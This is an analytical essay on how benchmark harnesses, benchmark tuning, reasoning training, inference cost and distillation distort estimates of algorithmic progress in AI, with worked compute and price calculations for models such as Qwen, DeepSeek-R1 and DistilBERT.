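| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, Astra keeps only its written notes from one request to the next. The Provider Adapter also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning and compresses long conversations. OpenAI designed these features for its models, and using them is legitimate. ARC Prize publishes both results because the Standard harness compares models from different developers under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with its developer's own tools for managing memory.

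The run that scored 99.9 per cent also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the run that scored 62.7 per cent. On the combinations of game and reasoning setting that both harnesses solved, the Provider Adapter used 49 per cent fewer tokens than the Standard harness. With the Standard harness, the model probably had to work out again things it had already worked out.

The model and its training compute were the same in both cases, so the extra 37 points can't be a saving in training compute. They would look like one if a researcher compared an old model on the first harness with a new model on the second. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many news reports, including TNW's own, made this mistake when they compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness.

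On the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent. If we treat the scores as success rates, that is a rise of 3.0 in log-odds, against 9.4 in the mixed comparison. Most of the apparent improvement in the mixed comparison therefore came from the change of harness.

A better harness is also a form of progress, and older models can benefit from it too. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported the effect of the same two features, preserved reasoning and compressed conversations, using GPT-5.6 Sol as its example. To separate progress in harnesses from progress in training, researchers would need to test old models with new harnesses. Results published over several years usually don't allow this separation, because developers tend to test each model with the software they have at the time.

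### How far the gains carry over

Training for one benchmark can raise scores on others in the same format. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues removed the newer models' advantage on the multiple-choice version of HellaSwag by fine-tuning all the models on the practice questions for MMLU. The Rosetta Stone paper's comparison of reported and unreported benchmarks would miss such a gain.

Gains from training for a benchmark are less likely to carry over to a different kind of task. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model with a fixed training budget and varied the share of data that came from Chatbot Arena. Raising that share from zero to 70 per cent increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena questions, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but did little for other tasks. Developers with many models on Arena also collect more of this data. When the researchers increased their private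 models on Arena from one to three, the share of Arena's prompts that they received rose from 5.9 to 19.4 per cent.

The Rosetta Stone data also contain signs of specialisation, such as the Claude models' strength in coding, but Ho and colleagues can detect it only where models differ. If every developer trained its newer models for coding, their coding scores would rise together, and the method would count at least part of that rise as an increase in general capability.

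The 2026 study of model rankings suggests a way to separate the two. When all 61 models were equally prepared, a single factor explained 86 per cent of the variation in their scores across 24 benchmarks. The researchers interpret this factor as a model's potential, meaning how well it can do a task after training for it. They attribute much of the remaining variation in ordinary scores to differences in how well the models were prepared. For base models, perplexity before fine-tuning predicted scores afterwards, which is a reason to expect this bias to affect loss-based estimates less.

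A model's potential is the better guide for someone who plans to adapt it to a new task. For someone who will use the model as it is, preparation also matters if it covers their task. But all these results compare one benchmark with another. Much practical work has no fixed format or answer key, so benchmark gains could carry over to it less well than to other tests.

### How large the discount should be

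Anson Ho thinks that tuning calls for only slightly more scepticism about fast progress. He notes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that Ajeya Cotra, in her "biological anchors" report on AI timelines, lowered her estimate of software progress partly because of tuning, and that Tom Davidson used a similar argument in his work on how quickly AI might take off.

The best evidence for a larger discount comes from the models with the highest scores for their compute. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues drew a line through the best scores at each level of compute, first for the older models and then for all 56. The area between the two lines measures how far the newer models had advanced. Equal preparation reduced that area sixfold on MMLU, from 0.18 to 0.03, and about fivefold on GSM8k, from 0.42 to 0.08.

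If the lines are roughly parallel and equally steep before and after preparation, a sixfold smaller area means that the horizontal distance between them is also six times smaller. That distance is on a logarithmic scale, so the true saving in compute is the sixth root of the apparent one, and dividing the yearly rate by six would be wrong. An apparent tenfold saving would be only about 1.5-fold.

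That discount would be too large for the estimates by Scher and by Ho and colleagues. It comes from a period when developers were just starting to prepare models for two particular benchmarks, and it removes some real skill at mathematics. Both later estimates also use a much wider range of tests.

Smaller discounts would still lower the Rosetta Stone estimate of 5.9× a year. If a tenth of the yearly rise in algorithmic quality came from benchmark preparation that doesn't carry over to other work, the rate would be 4.9×. It would be 3.8× if the share were a quarter and 2.4× if it were half. Ho's view fits the 4.9× figure best.

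How much to discount the measured rate of progress depends on what the rate is used for. A small discount is reasonable for predicting how soon a cheaper model will match today's best at coding or mathematics, because developers train for those tasks and users benefit from the result. A discount of a quarter or more is easier to defend for work that developers have not trained their models to do. Giving older and newer models equal preparation removed nearly all of the newer models' advantage on MMLU and GSM8k, and between a fifth and all of it on the five harder benchmarks.

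## Reasoning training and the cost of longer answers

Reasoning training teaches a model to work through a problem in writing before it answers. Developers often begin by fine-tuning the model on worked solutions. They then have it write many attempts at problems with known answers, and use reinforcement learning to favor the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers. Over many rounds, the model learns to split a problem into steps, check its results and start again after a mistake.

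Longer reasoning raises scores because a language model does a limited amount of computation for each token it writes, so it can do little work on a hard problem if it has to answer immediately. If it first writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning, it does thousands of times as much computation and can refer back to its intermediate results.

Reasoning models use most of their extra compute after training. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI think the early reasoning models they studied most likely took less than 20 per cent more training compute than the models they were built on. But longer reasoning adds compute to every answer, and estimates of algorithmic progress based on training compute leave this out. In the comparison with GPT-3, for example, gpt-oss-20b scored about 5 points higher on MMLU at its highest reasoning setting than at its lowest. That is about an eighth of the 41-point gap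 between the two models, and it required no extra training.

### How much o1 gained

To measure the gain, Ho and Berg fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models without reasoning training:

s = σ(a log F + c)

Here s is the score as a fraction, F is pretraining compute, and a and c are numbers chosen to fit the data. From the curve, they found the compute F* at which a GPT model would match o1's score, and divided it by F₀, the compute used for GPT-4o. If GPT-4o lies on the curve, the result is

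F* / F₀ = exp((L₁ − L₀)/a),

where L₁ and L₀ are the log-odds of the o1 and GPT-4o scores. The slope a has the same role as k in the Rosetta Stone method, so a small error in it can cause a large error in the gain.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, o1's gain was about 9×. The researchers also used two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and a mock AIME competition, and compared GPT-4o with other OpenAI reasoning models. They did the same for two of Anthropic's Claude models. The gains ranged from about 1× to 100×, with a central estimate of around 10×.

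They suggest that reasoning training may have been a larger advance than the transformer on these benchmarks. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* extrapolates a 352-fold gain for transformers, and if that figure is even roughly right, the suggestion is doubtful.

Comparing Claude models shows roughly how much of the gain comes from training and how much from longer answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without "extended thinking", a mode in which it reasons at length. Ho and Berg compared both modes with the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found that reasoning training and extended thinking contributed about equally. If the total gain was 10×, each contributed about 3.2×, because the two factors multiply.

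Extended thinking made Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output 10 to 20 times longer. Even without it, the model wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so part of the gain attributed to training may also come from longer answers.

Ho and Berg list several reasons to doubt their figures:

- The gain depends on how many tokens the model may use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to gain more when its limit was higher.
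- Pretraining methods also improved across the GPT models, which changes the fitted curve. The researchers think this could make the gain from reasoning look too small.
- They don't know that each reasoning model was built on the model they compared it with. OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet may differ from its predecessor in more than reasoning training.
- There are few data points, and some scores may be contaminated.

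The largest gains also refer to models that nobody can train today, because there isn't enough text for pretraining runs many orders of magnitude larger than current ones. These uncertainties make 9× a poor basis for precise calculations, but it is much more certain that reasoning models gained a lot on hard mathematics and science.

### Longer answers or more pretraining

A developer could match the 3.2× gain from extended thinking by pretraining a larger model instead. Which option is cheaper depends on how much people use the model. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) uses the rule of thumb that a model's size rises with the square root of its training compute. By that rule, a model with 3.2 times the training compute would have about 1.8 times as many parameters and cost about 1.8 times as much per token.

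Let P be the smaller model's number of parameters and D the number of tokens in its training data. Training takes about 6PD operations, and writing a token takes about 2P. Let n be the total number of tokens users would receive if all answers were short, and let m be the factor by which extended thinking lengthens them. The larger model needs 2.2 × 6PD, or about 13PD, of extra training compute. Extended thinking on the smaller model uses 2Pn(m − 1.8) more compute for the answers than the larger model would. The two costs are equal when

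n = 6.5D / (m − 1.8).

The break-even point is about 0.8D if thinking makes answers 10 times longer, and about 0.4D if it makes them 20 times longer. Longer answers therefore save compute on a model with few users, but use more on a heavily used model, where the total length of short answers would have approached that of the training data. In practice, developers can do better than this by turning thinking off for easy questions.

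### Progress or a transfer of cost

Aaron Scher uses each reasoning model's score at its highest reasoning setting and counts the whole gain as algorithmic progress, despite Rohin Shah's objection that users pay for part of it. Scher's comparison with the transformer is fair for the gain from better training, but weaker for the gain from longer answers, because using a transformer doesn't require answers to be 10 or 20 times longer.

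Scher also argued that the cost of running a model matters little for the most dangerous capabilities. He cited a study in which language models developed cyberattacks for about $24 per success. At that price, whether a model can carry out an attack at all matters more than how many tokens it needs. Shah replied that models are still far from doing a catastrophic task that cheaply. He preferred to look at tasks that are economically useful now, where the cost does matter.

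The right measure therefore depends on the question. Training compute is the right measure for estimating how many developers could build a model with a given capability, because a developer must finish training a model before using it. A prediction of when a company will find it worthwhile to use AI for a task could be badly wrong if it leaves out the cost of answers.

Even if all of the gain counts as progress, a trend that includes the first use of reasoning training may not continue at the same rate. Developers can keep improving the method, but they can adopt it only once. If adopting it multiplies efficiency by G during a period of T years, it multiplies the average yearly rate by G^(1/T). A tenfold gain makes the rate 1.6 times higher over five years, 3.2 times higher over two years and 32 times higher over eight months. A fitted line can exaggerate the effect further, because with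 evenly spaced data, a sudden gain in the middle of the period affects the slope 1.5 times as much as this formula suggests.

Scher's lines at 15 and 20 index points run from March 2023 to July 2025 and show rates of 11× and 9× a year. The first model on both lines, GPT-4, had no reasoning training. The last is probably EXAONE 4.0 (1.2B), which has a reasoning mode. If reasoning training produced a tenfold gain over those 28 months, it would raise the yearly rate by a factor of 2.7, and the two rates without that gain would be about 4× and 3×. But reasoning training may add less than tenfold on an index of ten varied tests.

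The lines at 35 and 40 points begin on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, so they probably start with a model that already had reasoning training. They still show rates of 26× and 17× a year. The introduction of reasoning training cannot explain those rates, although better reasoning training or longer answers might.

The same calculation gives a rough idea of the effect on the Rosetta Stone estimate. With k at 0.168, a tenfold gain adds 0.168 × log 10, or 0.39 units of capability. Over the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, that averages 0.16 units a year, slightly more than half the measured annual rise of 0.297 in algorithmic quality. Subtracting it would lower the estimate of progress from 5.9× to about 2.2× a year. This probably subtracts too much, because reasoning training helps less on many of the 38 benchmarks than on the mathematics and science tests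 that Ho and Berg used.

### Two Qwen models

Scher checked his trend by comparing two Alibaba models released about seven and a half months apart. Qwen2.5-72B uses all of its 72 billion parameters for every token. The newer Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3.3 billion for any one token, a design called mixture of experts. In reasoning mode, it scored higher than Qwen2.5-72B.

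The 6PD rule, counting only active parameters, gives their training compute:

- Qwen2.5-72B: 6 × 72 billion × 18 trillion = 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP
- Qwen3-30B-A3B: 6 × 3.3 billion × 36 trillion = 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP

Scher added 10 per cent to each model's training compute to account for post-training, giving 8.6 × 10^24 and 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The newer model used 11 times less compute, equivalent to a reduction by a factor of about 46 a year. Two models chosen for their unusual efficiency can't establish a general rate, but the saving between them is large.

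Reasoning training does not seem to explain most of that saving. Scher also compared the two base models, which had only been pretrained, and found their capabilities very close. So even before reasoning training, the newer model nearly matched the older one with about a tenth of the compute. Better data, the mixture-of-experts design or preparation for the benchmarks could explain this. Reasoning training then helped put the newer model ahead.

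Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, or 1.4 × 10^11 operations for Qwen2.5-72B and 6.6 × 10^9 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The newer Qwen3 model therefore needs about 22 times less compute per token. But it generated about 60 million tokens on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 8.5 million for Qwen2.5-72B, so it used only about three times less compute on the whole index (about 4.0 × 10^17 operations, compared with 1.2 × 10^18).

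The total compute a model uses over its lifetime is

training compute + number of answers × compute per answer.

The table applies this formula to the two models, counting each complete run of the index as one unit of use. The newer model would produce about 60 trillion tokens over a million runs.

| Runs of the index | Qwen2.5-72B (FLOP) | Qwen3-30B-A3B (FLOP) | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 × 10^24 | 7.8 × 10^23 | 11× |
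| 1 million | 9.8 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 8× |
| 10 million | 2.1 × 10^25 | 4.7 × 10^24 | 4.4× |
| 100 million | 1.3 × 10^26 | 4.0 × 10^25 | 3.2× |

The newer model uses less compute at any level of use, but its advantage shrinks as use grows. The calculation leaves out the compute needed to read the questions and to refer back to earlier text. The latter grows with the length of an answer, so the real saving in compute during use is probably less than threefold.

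By Scher's figures, Qwen3-30B-A3B needed less computation than the older Qwen2.5-72B but was between 11 and 44 times as expensive to run, depending on the provider. Running the index on Qwen2.5-72B cost about $3.40, at the median price of three providers, $0.40 per million output tokens. Running it on Qwen3-30B-A3B cost about $38 at the prices of Fireworks, a hosting company, and $151 at Alibaba's own.

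List prices are a poor guide to computation here. Scher's prices for the newer model, $0.60 per million output tokens at Fireworks and $2.40 at Alibaba, are higher than the $0.40 he used for the older one, although the newer model needs 22 times less arithmetic per token. Part of the difference may come from comparing different providers, whose prices vary widely. A server also has to keep all 30 billion parameters in memory even though it uses few at a time, and companies set prices according to what customers will pay. Scher expected that the newer model cost providers less per token to run.

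Users still have to pay the listed price. If an H100 costs $2 an hour and runs at the rate assumed earlier for gpt-oss-20b, the saving in training compute is worth about $11 million. At Fireworks prices, the extra cost of using the newer model would exceed that saving after about 300,000 runs of the index.

### Measures that include the cost of use

Researchers can avoid much of the problem by measuring what it costs to get a given score, including all the tokens a model writes. Gundlach and colleagues did this for April 2024 to November 2025 by multiplying the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest listed price at the time. They estimated how fast that cost fell for models with the same score. Their main results cover only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

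The table gives the yearly fall in price. "Open" models are models anyone can download and run. The last column excludes the effect of cheaper hardware.

| Benchmark and models | Yearly fall | 90% interval | Without hardware gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, all | 5.3× | 2.4× to 11.5× | 3.7× |
| GPQA Diamond, open | 4.6× | 2.2× to 9.6× | 3.2× |
| Mock AIME, all | 11.7× | 5.3× to 25.9× | 8.2× |
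| Mock AIME, open | 4.7× | 1.9× to 11.3× | 3.3× |
| SWE-bench Verified, all | 4.7× | 0.7× to 32× | 3.3× |

They base their overall estimate of 5× to 10× a year on these results. To estimate algorithmic progress, they use only the open models, because many companies can host an open model and competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. After they adjust for hardware, about 3× a year remains.

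The exact size of the hardware adjustment has little effect on the result. The researchers assumed that hardware costs fell 30 per cent a year, which means dividing by about 1.43. Epoch AI has since estimated that AI chips' performance per dollar rose about 49 per cent a year from 2023. With that figure, the result is still about 3×.

The choice of models affects the estimate much more. When the researchers included every open model, the price fell only 1.2× a year on GPQA Diamond and 2.7× on the mock AIME. They suggest that many developers were aiming for something else, such as speed or other abilities. The 3× figure therefore describes the models that offered the best value on these tests, and the market as a whole may have improved more slowly.

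This 3× measures the computation needed to use a model, so it isn't directly comparable with rates for training compute. By the square-root rule above, a model that needs a ninth of the training compute is about 3 times smaller and uses a third as much computation per token. If answers stayed the same length, a 9× yearly fall in training compute would produce a 3× yearly fall in the computation needed to use a model. The finding is therefore compatible with estimates that training efficiency improves by well over 3× a year.

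Gundlach and colleagues also measured how much scores had improved at a fixed price. Among the best-value models on GPQA Diamond, the log-odds of a correct answer rose by 1.30 a year, but by only 0.68 when the cost of running the benchmark was held constant. About half of the improvement was therefore associated with higher spending. Holding cost constant reduced the yearly rise less on the other two tests, from 2.6 to 2.2 on the mock AIME and from 1.10 to 0.89 on SWE-bench Verified.

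The extra spending may not have caused the improvement, because expensive models are often also larger and better trained. Controlling for price made no difference among the seven models that set new records on GPQA Diamond, but seven models are too few to separate the effects of price and time. The price of running the best available model rose 3× to 18× a year across the three benchmarks, even as the price of reaching each fixed level of performance fell.

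Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reached a more optimistic conclusion about affordability. It measured progress by the length of task, in human working time, that models can complete more than half the time. Progress was just as fast when it limited spending to a fixed share of what a human would cost, between a quarter and a thirty-second. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the result from Gundlach and colleagues, who held the cost of one benchmark constant, because Redwood's limit allows more spending on longer tasks.

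Newer models also need fewer tokens to reason. Epoch AI compared two models that scored about 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens at its high reasoning setting. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million at its low setting. The long answers of the first reasoning models were therefore partly temporary. The total cost fell only about threefold, a rate of about fivefold a year, because GPT-5.2 costs more per token.

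In September 2026, Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI reported a faster fall in cost. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, they tracked the cheapest model that could reach each score on five benchmarks, and included the tokens it used in the cost. From 2023, the cost fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13× a year. It fell fastest just after a model first reached a given score, by 66 per cent a quarter (about 75× a year), and had slowed to 32 per cent a quarter (about 5× a year) two years later.

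A yearly rate therefore depends heavily on how recently models first reached the score. Emberson and Roodman suggest, without testing it, that developers can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall in price comes from shrinking profit margins. They also warn, as Pplware notes, that developers may have tuned their models for these benchmarks. Counting tokens doesn't correct for scores inflated by such tuning.

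### The price of the whole market

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found that price per token fell much more slowly across the wider market. Zhu combined 21,024 listed prices with a capability scale based on 4,605 benchmark scores to estimate how the price of a given capability changed across all the models on sale. Between January 2025 and July 2026, it fell by about 40 per cent a year, or a factor of 1.7 (0.51 a year on a logarithmic scale, 95 per cent interval 0.11 to 0.89). The studies that found falls of 5× to 13× a year followed the best-value or cheapest models, which explains part of the difference.

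Prices of existing models hardly changed, and nearly all the improvement came from better models entering the market at similar prices. Half of the total fall occurred in February and September 2025, and the models that arrived in February included the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Measuring price per token fully counts the higher scores of such models but leaves out the added cost of their longer answers.

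A price per completed task would correct this, but Zhu could not establish whether that price had fallen. One version of the index rose by 0.31 a year on a logarithmic scale, another rose by 0.79 and a third fell by 0.48. All three uncertainty intervals include zero. Zhu has withdrawn a result for the price per task that appeared in an earlier version of the paper.

The main difficulty is that Artificial Analysis counted tokens per task only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to assume that each model used the same number in every earlier month. The data also include only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's list of the cheapest, so the inconclusive result doesn't contradict their 13× estimate.

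Of the ten benchmarks that link older and newer models on the capability scale, six behaved differently for models from different years, which could be a sign of contamination. When Zhu removed these six, the ranking of models barely changed (correlation 0.998), but the estimated yearly fall shrank from 0.51–0.89, depending on the statistical method, to 0.34–0.38.

This supports the earlier point that benchmarks can rank models correctly and still give the wrong rate of progress. It doesn't prove that the six benchmarks are contaminated, because models from different years differ in other ways too. With Zhu's preferred method, the drop was also small enough to be due to chance.

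### Reinforcement learning missing from compute counts

A price covers only the use of a model, so these studies don't show how much compute reasoning training takes. Most training compute estimates don't either, because they cover only pretraining. The omission is small for the early reasoning models. o1 probably took at most 20 per cent more training compute than GPT-4o, and counting the full 20 per cent would lower its gain on GPQA Diamond from 9× to 7.5×.

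Reinforcement learning can use much more compute than this, because the model has to write out its attempts before it can learn from them. Writing a token takes about 2P operations and learning from it takes about another 6P, for a total of about 8P per token, compared with 6P in pretraining. To use as much compute in reinforcement learning as in pretraining, a developer would need three-quarters as many tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, that would be 27 trillion tokens, or 2.7 billion attempts of 10,000 tokens each.

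Longer attempts and harder problems both make reinforcement learning more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the rising cost of running benchmarks is a sign that the cost of this training is rising, since both require models to write long answers to difficult questions.

Scher thinks post-training used a small share of the compute for most of the models he studied, but he names Grok 4 as an exception that used a lot. If developers keep increasing post-training compute faster than pretraining compute, leaving it out will continue to inflate measured rates of progress. Estimates for models from late 2024 and 2025 may therefore not hold for models from 2026.

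### Why checkable answers matter

Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can reliably tell a good answer from a bad one. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the correct one or run code against a set of tests, so a developer can score millions of attempts at little expense and with few errors. Short stories have no comparable test, and a model trained on an imperfect judge's scores may learn to match the judge's preferences instead of writing better.

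The results broadly fit this explanation. In the benchmark data that Ho and Berg examined, reasoning models scored far above the trend for other models on the mock AIME, but showed little improvement on a creative writing test or on GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken. OpenAI reportedly found little improvement in personal writing from o1-preview, an early version of o1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much from a large thinking allowance on the mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond.

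Developers have also put more effort into mathematics than into most other subjects, so the two explanations are hard to separate. There are also exceptions. Reasoning models did better than GPT-4.5 on AidanBench, a test of open-ended creative answers, although GPT-4.5 probably used more training compute and was known for good writing. They also improved on VPCT, a test that uses images. Only about a tenth of the benchmarks Ho and Berg examined showed essentially no improvement, and scores on most of the others rose by more than 5 percentage points.

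Reasoning training works best on tasks whose answers are easy to check. Most benchmarks consist of such tasks because they are easy to mark, so the tests used to measure algorithmic progress favour reasoning training. A tenfold gain on competition mathematics may correspond to a much smaller gain in work such as drafting a contract or advising a patient, where there is no list of correct answers. Developers are trying to close this gap. In 2025, OpenAI used its work on the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants have to write full proofs, to develop general training methods for answers that are hard to check.

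## Distillation and the teacher's uncounted compute

Most training compute figures also leave out the compute used by other models. In distillation, a developer trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model, which is usually larger or stronger. The student can then reach the same performance with much less compute than it would need without the teacher. Its benchmark scores may be accurate, but its recorded compute covers only its own training, so the teacher's contribution looks like algorithmic progress.

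### How a student learns from a teacher

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Ordinary pretraining uses only the token that did come next as the target. A student can instead learn from the teacher's probabilities, which also indicate how plausible each alternative is. In *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019) used this method to train a smaller version of BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words. To complete "the beginning of a beautiful", BERT gives high probabilities to "day" and "life" and lower ones to a long list of other reasonable words, whereas an ordinary training example would contain only one of them.

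The student learns by minimising

−Σ tᵢ log sᵢ,

where tᵢ is the teacher's probability for word i and sᵢ is the student's. The sum is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are the same. Sanh and colleagues also started their student from a copy of every second layer of BERT. Starting from random values instead lowered its average score on GLUE, a set of nine language tests, by 3.7 points. Removing the teacher's probabilities from its training lowered the score by 3.0. The student therefore benefited from BERT's training in two ways, through BERT's outputs and through its parameters.

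A developer without access to the teacher's probabilities can train the student on the teacher's written answers. Most people now call this distillation too, though the term originally referred to training on the probabilities. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to distil its reasoning model R1 into smaller models. Epoch AI estimates that these examples average about 5,000 tokens each, for a total of around 4 billion tokens.

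Synthetic data is a broader category that includes any training text written by a model, such as exercises or reworded web pages. A developer might have a model write out each step of the solution to a simple mathematics problem. Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K2, had models generate whole practice environments, including the tasks, the tools and the marking criteria. When synthetic data contains equivalents of test questions, it inflates the score as well as hiding compute.

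### What the compute count leaves out

Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, a 2025 essay by Venkat Somala, Anson Ho and Séb Krier, divides the compute behind a distilled model into training the student, training the teacher and running the teacher to produce its outputs. Epoch AI's own compute estimates include a model's pretraining and post-training but not the generation of synthetic data. The EU's AI Act counts synthetic data generation towards training compute, while President Biden's executive order on AI, no longer in force, did not.

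The compute needed to run the teacher depends on the method. Supplying probabilities takes about a third as many operations per parameter as training does. If a teacher ten times the student's size supplies them for all of the student's training data, it uses more than three times as much compute as training the student.

Generating written answers takes far less compute. R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so writing 4 billion tokens takes about 3 × 10^20 FLOP. The largest Qwen student has 32 billion parameters. If Alibaba pretrained it on 18 trillion tokens, like the 72-billion-parameter version, that took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Writing the examples added less than 0.01 per cent to that, and the addition would still be trivial if DeepSeek threw away most of R1's attempts. The uncounted compute that matters is R1's own training, which Epoch AI estimates took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP,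 more than the student's entire pretraining.

Microsoft's phi-4, which is known for using an unusually large share of synthetic data, falls between these cases. According to Epoch AI, generating that data with GPT-4o took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining phi-4. Leaving out the generation would understate phi-4's compute by a factor of only 1.25, but leaving out GPT-4o's training could understate it by much more.

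As with missing post-training compute, the yearly rate is biased by a factor of u₁/u₀, where u is the true compute divided by the counted compute. If a developer used no teacher last year and this year uses one that took ten times the student's compute, u rises from 1 to 11. Adopting distillation is a one-time change, but the bias continues because teachers keep growing. If the developer trains a student of the same size a year later, using a teacher that took 40 times the student's compute, u rises from 11 to 41, and the measured rate is still 3.7 times higher than it would be with the teacher fully counted. This fourfold growth in teacher compute is realistic, because frontier pretraining compute has been growing 4 to 5 times a year.

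### How much distillation saves

DistilBERT has 40 per cent fewer parameters than BERT and scored 77.0 on GLUE, 97 per cent of BERT's 79.5. Somala, Ho and Krier say that training it took only 3 per cent of BERT's compute. In Epoch AI's later essay on software progress, Ho expresses this as a 30- to 40-fold saving.

The 3 per cent figure is doubtful. Sanh and colleagues don't say how much compute BERT took. They compare DistilBERT's training, about 90 hours on eight chips, with a day on 1,024 chips for RoBERTa, a later model from another developer. DistilBERT used 2.9 per cent as many chip-hours as RoBERTa, which may be where the figure comes from, but its teacher was BERT, not RoBERTa.

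A saving calculated this way would be too high in any case, because DistilBERT did not quite match BERT. On RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, it scored 59.9 against BERT's 69.3. The saving should be measured against the compute an ordinary model would need to match DistilBERT's overall score of 77.0, and that is probably less than BERT used.

There are more recent results for R1 and its students, which Ho collected for Epoch AI:

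| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Ho concludes that distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA and by orders of magnitude on MATH. The smallest student still solves most MATH problems, but on GPQA it does little better than guessing among four options. A likely explanation is that a small model can learn calculation methods from its teacher but has too few parameters to store much scientific knowledge.

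R1's worked solutions taught the Qwen models to reason at length, so these savings combine the effect of distillation with much of the gain from reasoning training and longer answers. A developer could have obtained some of that gain without a teacher, through its own reinforcement learning.

Evidence from wider sets of tests points to smaller savings. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training method, so Ho treats 6× as an upper limit on distillation's contribution. Judging by their speed, OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they are based on. In direct comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time. But the mini models often do worse on questions that require extensive factual knowledge, and Ho suspects that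 distilled models in general are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks, which would inflate their scores.

Ho tentatively concludes that distillation can let a developer nearly match a frontier model's broad abilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. He would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same range of abilities.

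A several-fold reduction in compute from distillation is enough to affect the published rates. Suppose distillation cut the compute needed by the models at the end of a two-year trend line to a third, and the models at the start had no teachers. Distillation would then have raised the yearly rate by a factor of 1.7, and removing its effect would lower Aaron Scher's median from 16× to about 9×. If the reduction were tenfold, the median would fall to about 5×.

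### How to charge for a teacher

Suppose an earlier model took 10^25 FLOP to train. A developer then spends another 10^25 FLOP on a teacher and distils it into a student, whose own training takes 10^24 FLOP. The student performs as well as the earlier model. Ignoring the small cost of running the teacher, the gain is

E / (S + T/n),

where E, S and T are the training compute of the earlier model, the student and the teacher, and n is the number of students that share the teacher's cost.

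| Accounting rule | Compute charged to the student | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the teacher | 1 × 10^24 FLOP | 10× |
| Charge the teacher in full | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | none (0.9×) |
| Share the teacher among ten students | 2 × 10^24 FLOP | 5× |

Excluding the teacher's compute gives the compute a developer needs if it can already use a teacher. This is the right figure for predicting how soon other companies will match a model whose outputs they can buy or download, because training another student takes only 10^24 FLOP once the teacher exists.

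Counting all of the teacher's compute makes sense for a developer that has to start without a teacher. It would also help a government judge whether limiting large training runs could keep a capability out of reach. In this example a limit could do so, because no one can train the student until someone has used 10^25 FLOP to train the teacher.

Dividing the teacher's compute among its students gives the average compute behind each model in a family, which is useful for a company planning a range of products or for estimating how much compute the whole industry uses. This average is harder to apply to a single model, because the number of students can grow after release. With 100 students instead of ten, the gain rises from 5× to 9×, even though neither the student nor the distillation method has changed. Many teachers are also products, so it would be reasonable to attribute part of their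 compute to their direct use.

The same distinction affects whether distillation is worth doing. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) measured how a student's performance depends on the compute spent on it and on its teacher. If the teacher already exists or will serve many students, distillation beats ordinary pretraining up to a level of compute that rises with the student's size. If a teacher must be trained for only one student, ordinary pretraining is better.

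Epoch AI estimates about 4 × 10^25 FLOP for o1, a figure it calls speculative, and 4 × 10^24 for R1, the same tenfold ratio as in the example. R1 came close to o1 on some benchmarks a few months later. Ho thinks fast software progress makes R1's lower compute less surprising, especially if DeepSeek relied heavily on distillation. We don't know how heavily it did, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from better methods and how much from compute that another developer had used.

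### Whether to exclude distilled models

Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their main estimate because they wanted to know how capability depends on the compute in a model's final training run, and a teacher adds compute from outside that run.

Distilled models could also distort estimates of k, the return to compute. If a developer distils the smaller models in a family from the largest, the smaller ones will score higher than their own compute would predict. This makes the estimate of k too low and the estimated rate of progress too high. LLaMA 3.1 has a low k, but as far as the researchers know, Meta did not distil its smaller versions.

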